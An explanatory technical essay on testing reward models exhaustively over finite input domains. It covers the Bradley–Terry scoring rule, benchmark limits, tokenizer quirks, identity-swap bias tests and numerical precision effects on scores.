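# Exhaustive and bounded testing of reward models on finite input domains

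## Reward models and the inputs they score

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should be higher for responses that people prefer. Developers of large language models use reward models in place of human judges because a network can score far more responses than people can compare. Researchers usually test a reward model by scoring a sample of prompts and responses, then estimating how it behaves on others. But the model reads text made from a finite set of symbols, so the number of possible responses up to a given length is also finite. If that number is small enough, a tester can score every response and verify, for example, that no other single-symbol response to a prompt scores higher than a particular one.

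### From a language model to a single number

Language models read text in tokens, which are words, word fragments or symbols. A model's vocabulary is the finite list of all tokens it can read. Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and Google's Gemma 2 has one of about 256,000 (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*). A vocabulary includes words and word fragments from many languages and alphabets, fragments of computer code, emoji, stretches of blank space and control tokens that mark the structure of a conversation. Both model families also have separate tokens for a string at the start of a word and the same string inside a word, so two tokens may differ only by a leading space.

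An ordinary language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and its output layer converts that list into a score for each possible next token. To make a reward model, developers replace this output layer with a much smaller one that produces a single number. In the usual design, described in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the network reads the prompt and response together, and the new layer multiplies each entry of the hidden state at the last token by a learned weight and adds up the results. Lambert also covers outcome reward models, which estimate at every token whether an answer will turn out correct, and process reward models, which grade the steps of a chain of reasoning. Without a qualifier, "reward model" means the kind that gives one number for the whole response.

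Each training example is a comparison in which a person or an automated judge marks one of two responses to a prompt as chosen and the other as rejected. Human judges generally follow guidelines that the model's developers wrote, so their labels reflect preferences under those guidelines rather than what people prefer in general. The amount of data varies widely. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports 80,000 pairs for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a widely downloaded reward model, and more than 2.4 million for InternLM2-7B-Reward.

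### The Bradley–Terry formula and its free constant

Comparisons do not come with scores attached, so developers need a rule that links the two. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons. Write r(x, a) for the score of response a to prompt x. The probability that a judge prefers a to b is then

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(x, a)) / [exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b))] = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)),

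where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 2 points gives about 0.88, and a deficit of 2 points about 0.12.

Training adjusts the network's weights so that the choices in the data become as probable as possible. For one pair, the quantity to minimise is

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

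A pair with tied scores has a loss of about 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen response leads by 2 points and rises to 2.13 if it trails by 2 points. Training therefore adjusts the weights mostly in response to pairs that the network ranks incorrectly or ranks correctly by a small margin.

Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, and both scores belong to the same prompt. Suppose someone adds a number c(x) to every score for prompt x, and picks a different number for each prompt. Then

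[r(x, a) + c(x)] − [r(x, b) + c(x)] = r(x, a) − r(x, b).

Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged. A model that gives two answers scores of 5 and 3 fits the data as well as one that gives them 105 and 103. The final layer in Lambert's example code includes such a constant. It adds the same amount to the chosen and rejected responses' scores, so its gradient from the loss is zero.

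The training data give meaning to the order of answers within one prompt and to the gaps between their scores, but not to a raw score on its own. If the best answer to one prompt scores 4 and the best answer to another scores 9, the second answer is not necessarily better. Nor does a score of zero separate good answers from bad ones. A trained network has a definite offset c(x) for each prompt, but the loss does not determine it, and another training run may produce a different one.

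Comparing raw scores between two models is riskier still, because the gaps between scores can also differ in size. Doubling all the scores would change the predicted probabilities, so in principle the training data determine the scale. But where the judges never disagree, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the scale depends partly on when the developers stop training. Lambert says the most common practice is to train for a single pass through the data, while *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that longer training can help.

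The argument about the free constant applies to models trained only on comparisons. Some developers also use absolute ratings, as in ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3. A rating scale may constrain the scores further.

### What the score does in training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. They measure the drift by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions lie apart, and multiply it by a chosen strength β. The language model that strikes the best possible balance between score and penalty has a known form:

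new probability of y = old probability of y × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The constant c(x) drops out here as well, because it multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by the same factor.

The highest-scoring inputs matter because of the exponential. With β at 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's probability by about 22,000 relative to its rivals. An odd answer that the starting model almost never produced can become common if the reward model scores it a few points too high. Real training only approximates this ideal and can reinforce only answers that the language model produces at some point, so a high score for a bizarre string creates a risk but doesn't mean the model will learn to produce it. Best-of-N sampling, in which a developer generates N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, also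 favors answers that are scored too high, but less strongly.

Lambert calls the reward signal at best a proxy objective and warns of over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising after the quality it was meant to track has stopped improving. A reward model's average error is a poor guide to that danger because optimisation pushes towards the top of the ranking, where a few large errors can do more damage than many small ones in the middle.

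### Accuracy on a fixed list

The standard way to evaluate a reward model is to count how often it ranks a list of answers correctly. The Allen Institute for AI released *RewardBench*, the first benchmark of this sort, in 2024. Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, and the items cover chat, reasoning and safety. The reward model wins an item when it scores the chosen response above the rejected one. In many items, the rejected response has a subtle but verifiable flaw, such as a bug or a factual error.

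RewardBench 2 is harder than its predecessor. It has 1,865 prompts, and for most of them the reward model must give its highest score to the one correct response among four, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing from 50% to 25%. The prompts fall into six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties. The final score is the unweighted average over the domains. The ties domain contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and separate right from wrong by more than it separates the right answers from each other. All of these measures use score differences within one prompt, so the free constant does not affect them.

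Malik and colleagues found that models scored about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the old one. Scores have risen since then, as this selection shows:

| Model | How it judges | RewardBench 2 score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | one number | 84.1 | *Skill-RM* (2026) |
| Auto-Rubric-Qwen3-32B | written rubrics | 82.3 | *Skill-RM* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (preview) | language model as judge | 77.2 | Malik and colleagues |
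| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | one number | 76.7 | Malik and colleagues |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | one number | 76.5 | Malik and colleagues |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | one number | 71.7 | Malik and colleagues |

The top two rows come from *Skill-RM*, a June 2026 paper on combining evaluation criteria, and the other four show the field in June 2025. A model with 8 billion parameters now beats an older one with 70 billion by more than seven points. The second Skywork series appeared in July 2025. A researcher's blog post at the time, *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, noted that the series' best model had beaten every rival on all six benchmarks in its technical report, and asked whether reward modelling was essentially solved. The Stanford AIMS Lab, which collects item-level benchmark results, lists *RewardBench* as saturated and *RewardBench 2*, with results for 188 models, as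 still unsaturated.

High accuracy is useful evidence, but Malik and colleagues describe its limits. Scores on RewardBench 2 correlate strongly with results in best-of-N sampling. The correlation is weaker for reinforcement learning, where a reward model from a different family than the language model being trained can do much worse than its benchmark score suggests. The highest-scoring reward model is therefore not always a safe choice.

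A benchmark also tests only the answers it lists, however good its prompts are. Suppose a reward model scores the chosen response to a prompt 3, the rejected response 1, and a meaningless string that isn't listed 9. The model gets full marks on that prompt, but an optimiser that finds the string will favour it over both listed answers. RewardBench 2 typically supplies four answers per prompt, while a Llama 3 reward model can receive about 128,000 different single-token answers to the same prompt. A tester who scores all of these single-token answers knows exactly which one scores highest.

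### Four billion floats

Testing every member of a set is an old idea in software, and the version that inspired work on reward models comes from numerical programming. In January 2014, the programmer Bruce Dawson published *There's Only Four Billion Floats—So Test Them All!* after coming across a blog post that offered fast new rounding functions and praised their correctness. The post's ceil function, which rounds up, gave wrong answers for many of the inputs it was supposed to handle, including the number 1.

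Computers commonly store a fractional number as a 32-bit "float", which has 2^32, or 4,294,967,296, possible patterns. Dawson argued that this is a small number for a modern machine. A programmer can run a rounding function on every float in about ninety seconds, by Dawson's figure, and compare each result with that of a slower function already known to be right. This leaves no input untested, whereas hand-picked test values can miss an input that nobody thought of. Random values can miss it too, since a million random draws have roughly one chance in 4,300 of hitting a particular pattern. Slower tests are also practical. The developers of the programming language Rust note in their test code that trying every 32-bit pattern takes about an hour.

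The same developers describe the exhaustive test as infeasible for anything larger than 32 bits. A 64-bit float has 2^64 patterns, about 18 billion billion. That is 2^32 times as many as a 32-bit float has, so a test that took ninety seconds would take roughly 12,000 years, or twelve years on a thousand computers working in parallel. Testing every pair of 32-bit inputs poses the same problem, since each pair has 64 bits.

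A tester's claims depend on whether every input can be checked. Gladman, Innocente and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision*, measured the errors of widely used mathematical libraries. For functions of one 32-bit number, they checked all 2^32 − 2^24 finite values. For 64-bit numbers, they had to search. Their program splits the range of inputs, tries at least a million random values in each part, and continues in the parts where it has found the largest errors.

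The arc-cosine function in Intel's library has a largest error of 0.501 units in the last place on 32-bit inputs (a unit is the gap between neighbouring floats). This figure is an upper bound because every input was checked. On 64-bit inputs the figure is 0.531, but this is only the largest error the search found, and a longer search might find a larger one. Readers need to know the method behind each figure to tell which is a guarantee. The bound applies only to a particular version of the code, and the team measuring these errors repeats its measurements as the libraries change. Zimmermann (2026) announced the latest round in August 2026 in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions*.

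Christian and colleagues used ten public reward models to score every single-token answer to a prompt, citing Dawson as a loose inspiration. Llama 3's vocabulary is about 33,000 times smaller than the set of 32-bit floats, but each test takes far more computation than testing a float because it runs text through a network with billions of parameters. There are also about 16 billion possible two-token answers.

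A tester can independently compute the correct rounding of every float, but nobody has a list of correct rewards for the 128,000 possible single-token replies to a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", which Christian and colleagues used. A complete run shows which token scores highest, which scores lowest, and whether any token on one list outranks any token on another. People still have to judge whether the order is good.

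## Choosing a finite set of inputs and stating what is to be shown

Before scoring every input in a set, a tester must decide which inputs belong to it and what the scores are meant to show. For example, Christian and colleagues ranked all single-token answers to one prompt. Their ranking proves nothing about two-token answers or a differently worded prompt.

### Five kinds of claim

Let the input domain D be the finite set of inputs about which the tester makes a claim. Each complete input x consists of a prompt and a response, and r(x) is its score. Most useful claims about D take one of five forms, which differ in how adding inputs to D affects them.

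| Kind of claim | Statement | If D grows |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | every x in D has r(x) ≤ c | may become false |
| Existential | some x in D has r(x) > c | stays true |
| Extremal | the highest score in D is M and the lowest is m | the new maximum is at least M and the new minimum at most m |
| Counting | a share p of D has r(x) > c | the number of such inputs cannot fall, but the share can move either way |
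| Relational | for every x in D, swapping one term for another moves the score by at most δ | may become false |

A witness is one input that shows a behaviour exists. A tester who finds a witness can report it without scoring any other input, whereas a universal claim needs a score for every input. An extremal claim needs both a witness and a universal claim, since M is the maximum if some input scores M and no input scores higher. The input that scores M is the optimal input, and the one that scores the minimum, m, is the pessimal input. A certificate is a finished computation that shows a property holds on all of D, and a completed run is a certificate for any of these claims.

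A claim with a fixed threshold c, such as "no answer scores above 5", describes one network but has no meaning in terms of preferences, because adding a constant to every score leaves the preferences unchanged. A tester can replace c with the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. For example, the claim "no single-token answer outscores 'I don't know'" depends only on score differences.

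Suppose a tester scores 128,000 single-token answers and finds that 128 of them, or 0.1%, beat the reference answer, the best by 4 points. Adding every two-token answer brings in about 16.4 billion new inputs. The original 128 still beat the reference, and the largest lead is still at least 4 points. But the share of answers that beat the reference could now be anything from less than one in 100 million to more than 99.999%. The earlier 0.1% doesn't narrow this range unless the tester has reason to think that longer answers resemble shorter ones.

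Removing inputs has the opposite effect. A universal claim remains true on every subset of D, while a witness may drop out.

### Scores without an answer key

Christian and colleagues concede that it is unclear how a model that combines many people's preferences about several objectives should ideally behave. Lacking correct rewards, they looked for an outside standard on EloEverything, a website where volunteers choose which of two things they rank higher. Their data contain about 1.8 million choices by 12,515 users. A tester can measure how closely a reward model's ranking matches the volunteers' ranking, but the users probably do not represent the wider population, and they saw pictures that the model did not receive. Close agreement would show that the model ranks things as these volunteers do, but not that their ranking is a good one.

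A complete run can prove how closely a model's ordering matches a published ranking, but it can't prove that the model's values are good. Scoring more inputs doesn't help, because the tester has no standard for judging whether values are good.

When software testers cannot look up a program's correct output, they can partly make up for this by checking a relation between two outputs, which is called metamorphic testing. Someone who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 can still check that a program returns the same value for 1.3 and π − 1.3, apart from rounding. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) used this method on language models that judge whether a rewritten program still behaves as before. The researchers altered the original programs in ways that should not affect their behaviour, such as adding comments or extra variables, and compiled and ran the variants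 to check. They limit their conclusion to these specific alterations.

For a reward model, the tester picks a change to the input that should not affect the score and checks how far the score moves. *reWordBench* (2025) did this with items from existing reward-model tests. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) reports that the benchmark applies 28 transformations and that small edits caused large drops in accuracy. Some of the transformations imitate natural noise and may not preserve the meaning exactly, so a change in score after one of them is not necessarily a mistake.

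So a relational test still depends on human judgement, though people may agree more easily that two answers deserve equal scores than on what the score should be. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender and had a language model label them under a policy developed with experts. In 1,737 pairs (about two-thirds), such as requests for cooking instructions, the answers should give the same advice in the same tone. In 379 pairs the difference matters, as when someone asks for notable female or male filmmakers. The remaining 466, such as requests for advice before a blind date, allow either approach. A tester who demanded equal treatment in all 2,582 pairs would count some correct behaviour as bias.

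Passing these tests is also weak evidence on its own. A broken reward model that scores every input zero passes them all, since no swap changes its score. A tester can guard against this by also requiring the score to fall after changes that should lower it, such as replacing a correct answer with a wrong one.

### Published identity swaps

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, put "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of otherwise unchanged responses. In one experiment, they trained a reward model from Llama 2 7B on answers from a Reddit forum for legal advice. The model scored a response with "I am a woman." higher than the same response without a prefix in 98.8% of cases, and higher than the same response with "I am a man." in about 90%. Adding "I am a woman." to only the worse of two answers lowered the model's accuracy at picking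 the better one by 18 percentage points, from a baseline of 79%.

A win rate counts how often one version beats the other and ignores the margin. A shift of 0.01 points, always in the same direction, produces a win rate of 100%, while large shifts in both directions can produce one of 50%. A tester needs the largest shift to establish a relational claim with a bound δ.

The choice of comparison matters too. On a dataset of machine-written answers from Anthropic, the reward models that Kumar and colleagues trained generally preferred no prefix to either gender prefix. This may not be a fault, because a chatbot's answer is arguably worse if it opens with "I am a woman." Swapping "woman" for "man" is a fairer test, since both versions are equally odd.

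In these experiments the swap is in the response, so both scores belong to the same prompt. A swap in the prompt is harder to interpret, because each version of the prompt has its own free constant. Demir and colleagues scored the same responses under two versions of each prompt with a Skywork reward model. The score was higher under the white version in 69% of cases and under the male version in 74%, with an average shift of about 0.24 points for both race and gender. A difference between the two versions' constants could produce this shift without any change in how the model ranks responses.

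To remove the constants, a tester can compare two responses a and b under both prompts, p and p′:

[r(p, a) − r(p, b)] − [r(p′, a) − r(p′, b)].

If this is zero, the swap leaves the gap between the two responses unchanged. Results from Demir and colleagues suggest it often isn't. Responses that a language model wrote for the white version gained 0.33 points on average from being scored under that version, while responses written for the black version gained only 0.15. For gender, the figures were 0.38 and 0.09. A constant would have added the same amount to every response, so the reward model must favour some content more under one prompt than the other. Reinforcement learning could pass that preference on to a language model.

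Researchers have run similar swaps on reward models that score pictures. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found the largest total gender gaps for stereotyped occupations such as nurse, receptionist and handyman.

### Token IDs and the text behind them

A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, gives every token a number called its token ID. The network receives these IDs instead of the text. The simplest domain for single-token answers is therefore every ID in the vocabulary, because the tester does not have to decide which tokens to include. But some IDs do not correspond to anything a person could type as an answer. The listing *Gemma 2 tokenizer vocabulary, as reviewable text (.spm)* shows 255,495 ordinary tokens among Gemma 2's 256,000. The rest are 245 user-defined tokens, 256 single bytes, three control tokens and a marker for unknown text. The Gemma documentation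 mentions 99 unused tokens that developers can define.

A model's table of token vectors can be longer than its vocabulary. *From Where Words Come* (2026) reports unused extra vectors in Qwen 2.5 Coder, a programming model. A loop over the whole table would score IDs that have no text.

Other tokens contain only part of a character. Computers store text as bytes, and most characters outside the basic Latin alphabet take more than one. Many tokenizers build tokens from bytes and can split a character across tokens. In *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024) counted 1,224 incomplete tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary, about 1% of the total. Software often displays each stray byte as the same replacement symbol, so a tester who converts token IDs to text and back can merge different tokens into one.

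Some tokens are valid text, but the tokenizer never produces them. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from small units and joins neighbouring pairs in a fixed order. If "information" always becomes "inform" and "ation", adding "mation" to the vocabulary doesn't change how that word is tokenized. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (Purason, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that turns a token into text, tokenizes that text, and checks whether the same single token comes back. If it doesn't, joining pairs can't produce the token within a longer text either, because the same joins would have worked on the token's text alone.

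Llama 3's tokenizer complicates this test because it can skip the joins and emit a token at once when a whole chunk of text matches an entry in the vocabulary. Every token passes trivially with this shortcut on, but with it off, some tokens fail even though they occur in practice. A tester who wants to know which tokens ordinary text can produce should therefore also check the tokenizer with the developers' settings.

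*Sticking to the Mean* (2025), a study of models that turn text into vectors, sorts IDs by a similar procedure. An ID is "undecodable" if it cannot be converted to text, and "unreachable" if it can but encoding that text does not return the same ID. Special tokens go on a separate list. None of these categories covers tokens that ordinary text can produce but that rarely or never appeared in training, the subject of *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024). Such tokens can trigger unwanted behaviour, which is a good reason to keep them in the domain.

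Whether unreachable IDs belong in the input set depends on how the reward model gets its input. A language model can emit ID sequences that no tokenizer would produce from text. If the training software passes these IDs straight to the reward model, the tester should include them. If the software converts them to text first, as it normally must when the two models have different vocabularies, the reward model receives only what its own tokenizer produces.

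A language model can also respond very differently to the same text when it is split into different tokens. Jang and colleagues asked language models to repeat phrases made of two incomplete tokens. Llama 3.1 failed on 48% of the phrases with the usual tokens, but on only 5% when the same phrases were split at character boundaries. They did not test reward models, but reward models start from language models like these, so a tester should not assume that a string gets the same score under every tokenization.

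Leading spaces create a different problem, because two token IDs can produce the same input. Christian and colleagues printed the 22 highest-scoring tokens for one Llama-based reward model, and six words appear twice, once with a leading space and once without, with the same score both times. A likely reason is the chat template, the code that wraps a conversation in control tokens before the network reads it. Llama 3's template strips blank space from both ends of a message, so " Freedom" and "Freedom" can become the same input. Then 128,000 IDs yield fewer than 128,000 distinct inputs, and a share calculated over IDs counts some inputs twice. It is safest to save the final ID sequences that enter the network and remove duplicates from those.

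Control tokens can change the structure of the input. If a tester uses the end-of-turn token as the answer, the reward model receives an empty answer with an extra end marker. Typing the same characters produces the control token under some tokenizer settings but not others. Testers can include control tokens in a run, but they should report those results separately from the results for ordinary answers.

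### Shared vocabularies and word lists

Comparing models with different vocabularies requires a common list of tokens, because a rank of 500 among 128,000 tokens is not equivalent to a rank of 500 among 256,000. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares Llama and Gemma language models on the 85,517 tokens that the two vocabularies share, about two-thirds of Llama's and one-third of Gemma's. This restriction makes the ranks comparable but leaves out tokens that may have more extreme scores, so the highest score among the shared tokens is only a lower bound on the highest score in either full vocabulary.

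The same researchers took another domain from two psychology word lists. One has 263 words related to agency, such as "success", or communion, such as "friends". The other has 2,040 words related to moral concerns such as fairness and loyalty. Testing every word with 54 prompts and ten reward models required about 1.24 million scores.

Experts had sorted these words into categories before anyone looked at a score, so a tester can make claims about whole categories. A list can also contain answers of several tokens, like "Freedom of the press" on EloEverything. But the claims cover only the list, and a list can shrink quickly when each word must be a token in two models' vocabularies. Only 82 nouns from the agency and communion list met this condition in a comparison of the underlying language models.

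### A template with three slots

A tester can use a template to build a domain of whole sentences that is small enough to score completely. For example, the prompt could be "Write one sentence for the staff newsletter", and one sentence frame for the responses could be "[Name], our [occupation], solved a difficult problem this week." Twelve such frames, 40 names and 25 occupations give 12 × 40 × 25 = 12,000 responses.

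Write r(f, n, o) for the score of the response with frame f, name n and occupation o. A relational property for this domain is that

|r(f, n, o) − r(f, n′, o)| ≤ 0.2

for every frame, every occupation and every pair of names n and n′. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.2 points means a predicted preference of about 55% to 45%, so the property limits how much a name alone can influence the comparison. The bound of 0.2 is a choice, and a tester should make it before seeing the results.

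The 780 pairs of names and 300 combinations of frame and occupation make 234,000 comparisons. The tester needs only 12,000 scores to check them all. For each of the 300 combinations, the tester subtracts the lowest of the 40 scores from the highest. The property holds exactly when none of these 300 gaps exceeds 0.2.

Suppose 299 of the gaps are 0.1 and the last is 0.9. The property is false even though the average gap is only about 0.10. The two names that produce the 0.9 gap form a witness, and the model predicts a 71% preference for one name over the other in otherwise identical sentences. Adding a 41st name would create 300 more inputs and 12,000 more comparisons. The witness would remain, and the largest gap could not shrink.

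A claim about groups is weaker than one about individual names. If 20 of the names are typical of women and 20 of men, the tester can compare the two groups' average scores for each occupation, but those averages may agree even when the scores for individual names differ a lot. Names also differ in length, token count and how common they are. Christian and colleagues found that reward models tend to score more frequent words higher, so a gap between two names need not reflect gender or ethnicity. Matching the names for frequency and token count before the test removes some of this ambiguity.

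Swapping words automatically in existing text introduces other errors. Demir and colleagues had to write rules for whether "her" becomes "him" or "his", and for leaving phrases such as "Black Friday" unchanged. Their rules do not change names, and they swap every gendered word they recognise, even if it refers to someone else in the text. Twelve frames are few enough for a person to read each one and correct the grammar by hand. The tester should also remove combinations that make no sense and report how many remain.

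Each slot added to a template multiplies the number of inputs. A fourth slot with 25 options raises the total to 300,000, and a fifth of the same size raises it to 7.5 million. Testers who cannot score that many can use a covering array, a smaller selection that still includes every combination of options within each small group of slots.

### The prompt and the chat template

The prompt and the markers around it are part of every input in D, and changing them can change the results substantially. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* scored four datasets with five reward models, then repeated the test with a template whose instruction suited the task better, without changing which answers counted as chosen and rejected. On the normal version of the items, the models' accuracy ranged from 0.417 to 0.585 with the original template and from 0.693 to 0.787 with the new one. InternLM2-7B's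 anti-stereotype score went from 0.373 to −0.220, so a tester who had tried only one template could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the direction of the model's bias.

Small differences in software can change the domain, just as a new template can. According to the notes to the *Gemma 2 tokenizer vocabulary*, Gemma, unlike some other models, does not put a word-boundary marker at the start of its input. Adding one by mistake changes the first token of every input, so the tester would have a complete set of scores for the wrong domain.

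A tester can make the prompt another slot. Running the newsletter template with 54 prompts takes 648,000 scores, and the resulting claim covers only those 54 prompts. With a single prompt, the claim would be that swapping any of the 40 listed names for another changes the score by at most 0.2 points in each of the 300 combinations of frame and occupation. It would apply only to a given version of the reward model and its tokenizer, one chat template and one newsletter prompt.

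## Scoring every input and getting numbers that can be trusted

A short program can score every answer on a tester's list for a chosen prompt. Deciding how far to trust the scores is harder, because the same reward model can give the same input slightly different scores on two computers, or on one computer when the batch size changes.

### The run, step by step

The pseudocode below scores every single-token answer to one prompt, as Christian and colleagues did, and adds some checks.

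```
prefix = token IDs of the template and prompt, up to the answer
suffix = token IDs that close the answer
domain = list of distinct answer token IDs
cache  = intermediate results of running the model on prefix

for each batch of fixed size in domain:
    scores = model(each ID + suffix, continuing from cache)
    save (ID, score) for every ID in the batch

check: saved rows = IDs in domain, none missing or repeated
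check: every score is an ordinary number
sort the rows by score
rerun the top and bottom 1,000 without the cache, in other
    batch sizes and in float32
```

The prefix has to stay the same for the whole run, but some templates change it automatically. The Llama 3.2 template normally inserts a date before the prompt, so a run that continues past midnight can score two different sets of inputs. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared language model outputs on different GPUs. In tests that spanned two days, the date alone made up to 37.6% of prompts appear to give different outputs on different GPUs. They then fixed the date. A reward model built on Llama 3.2 may inherit this template, so its testers should fix the date too.

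The cache avoids most of the computation. In these models, the intermediate results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the results for the prefix are the same for every answer. Suppose the prefix has 40 tokens, and the answer and suffix have one each. Scoring 128,000 answers means processing about 5.4 million tokens without the cache and about 256,000 with it.

A tester who wants a single score for each answer also needs a model that returns one result for the whole input rather than one for each token. The *Reward* example for vLLM, a popular program that runs language models, distinguishes these two kinds of model.

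Counting the saved rows catches a batch that crashed. The tester should also compare the IDs, because one missing ID and one repeated ID leave the count correct. A failed calculation can return a "not a number" value, which can scramble the order when the program sorts the list. Each score needs its token ID next to it because different tokens can look identical as text. The last batch is usually smaller than the others. Because batch size can affect the scores, the tester can fill the last batch with repeated inputs and discard the extra scores.

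### Number formats and the order of addition

Computers store fractional numbers in a limited number of bits, so they round most results. Large models commonly run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 7 bits for the fractional part of a number. Another 16-bit format, float16, has 10 such bits, and the 32-bit format float32 has 23. Between one power of two and the next, bfloat16 therefore has 2^7 = 128 evenly spaced values. The steps double in size at each power of two:

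| Size of the number | Step in bfloat16 | Step in float16 | Step in float32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 1/64 | 1/512 | 1/4,194,304 |
| 4 to 8 | 1/32 | 1/256 | 1/2,097,152 |
| 8 to 16 | 1/16 | 1/128 | 1/1,048,576 |
| 16 to 32 | 1/8 | 1/64 | 1/524,288 |

Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, where the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives roughly 0.0043. Adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which is just over halfway to 1.0078 and rounds up. But if 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 rounds down to 1 again. Float32 gives the same answer in both orders here, but not for every sum. For example, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 add up to slightly different float32 numbers in different orders.

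Every layer of a reward model computes many sums with thousands of terms. A GPU splits each sum into pieces, adds up each piece separately and combines the results. The software chooses the split based on the type of chip and the shape of the calculation, including the number of inputs in the batch. Different generations of chips also round differently inside their matrix units.

In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab attributed unrepeatable results to changes in server load, which change the batch size, and said the same problem affects models running on ordinary processors (quoted in Willison, 2025). It argued that the main cause is not parallel parts of a chip finishing in an unpredictable order, which is a common explanation. Repeating the same calculation on a single chip usually gives exactly the same bits, so a tester who runs the same program twice may find no differences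 and wrongly conclude that the scores contain no rounding noise.

### Measured differences between runs

Yuan and colleagues ran four language models in twelve setups, which combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. Each model always output the most probable next token, so in exact arithmetic every setup would have produced the same text. For one reasoning model on a set of math problems, more than 90% of the answers differed between setups in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in float32. On a competition test of 30 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation across the twelve setups of about 9 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in float32.

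These figures exaggerate the problem for a reward model. When a language model writes a long answer, one changed token alters everything after it, but a reward model scores a fixed text. A better guide is how much rounding changes the outputs for identical text. Cooper and colleagues measured this across three types of GPU, using the gap between the scores of the two most likely next tokens. The median change in the gap was 0.063 in bfloat16 and between 0.00002 and 0.00004 with float32 arithmetic.

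The bfloat16 figure is about the gap between adjacent bfloat16 values in the range from 8 to 16. Half of the changes were larger, so a tester should not treat it as an upper limit. The figure also comes from language models, and a reward model's scores can have a different scale, so the tester needs to measure the reward model's noise directly.

Noise also appears on a single GPU. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same questions alongside different neighbours in batches of 2 to 16 on four types of chip. Next-token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 changed much less.

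Similarly, under the Bradley–Terry formula, rounding matters most when two answers have close scores, where it can reverse which one is preferred. If rounding changes the gap between the scores by 0.063, a predicted preference of 50% can become 51.6%, while one of 99% can rise only to 99.06%.

Float32 reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. When Cooper and colleagues ran float32 arithmetic with the usual matrix software, two of the three GPUs gave results whose exact bits changed at every batch size they tried above one. Some programs also use less precision than their settings suggest. Unless someone switches TF32 off, modern NVIDIA chips often use this format for "float32" matrix multiplications, rounding the inputs to 10 fractional bits.

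Float32 also takes twice the memory and twice the running time of bfloat16, according to Yuan and colleagues. They reduced the memory by a third by storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to float32 for each multiplication. Cooper and colleagues built a faster version that fixes the order of addition, and the main matrix calculations then gave identical bits on all three GPUs. Other parts of the network, such as the attention layers, could still differ.

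### Ties in the published scores

Christian and colleagues printed their scores to three decimal places for a reward model built on the smallest Gemma 2. Near the top of the list are 4.281, 4.312 and 4.344, which match 4 + 9/32, 4 + 10/32 and 4 + 11/32. Near the bottom are −9.500 and −9.562, which match values 1/16 apart. Adjacent bfloat16 numbers are also 1/32 and 1/16 apart at those sizes, so the model probably produced its scores in that format.

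With steps this large, many tokens tie. Six tokens on the list score −9.500, including "murderous" and "murderers", and three share the lowest score of −9.625. All three are therefore pessimal, and their order in the table is arbitrary.

There are probably far more ties in the middle of the ranking. This model's average score was about −5.3, with a standard deviation of 1.4, over the tokens that the compared models share. Suppose half of Gemma's 256,000 tokens score between −8 and −4. Bfloat16 has only 128 values in that range, so each value would belong to about 1,000 tokens on average. A token's exact rank would then depend mostly on how the sorting program ordered the ties. Christian and colleagues avoided this in their comparison with human rankings by giving tied items their average rank.

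The list also includes "love" twice, with and without a leading space, scoring 4.344 and 4.312. "HOPE" appears twice too, at 4.156 and 4.125. Both gaps are exactly one bfloat16 step. If the template strips the space, as Llama 3's does, the two versions are the same input and the gap is only noise. Otherwise, the difference may be real. A tester who has saved the final token IDs can check whether the two inputs match.

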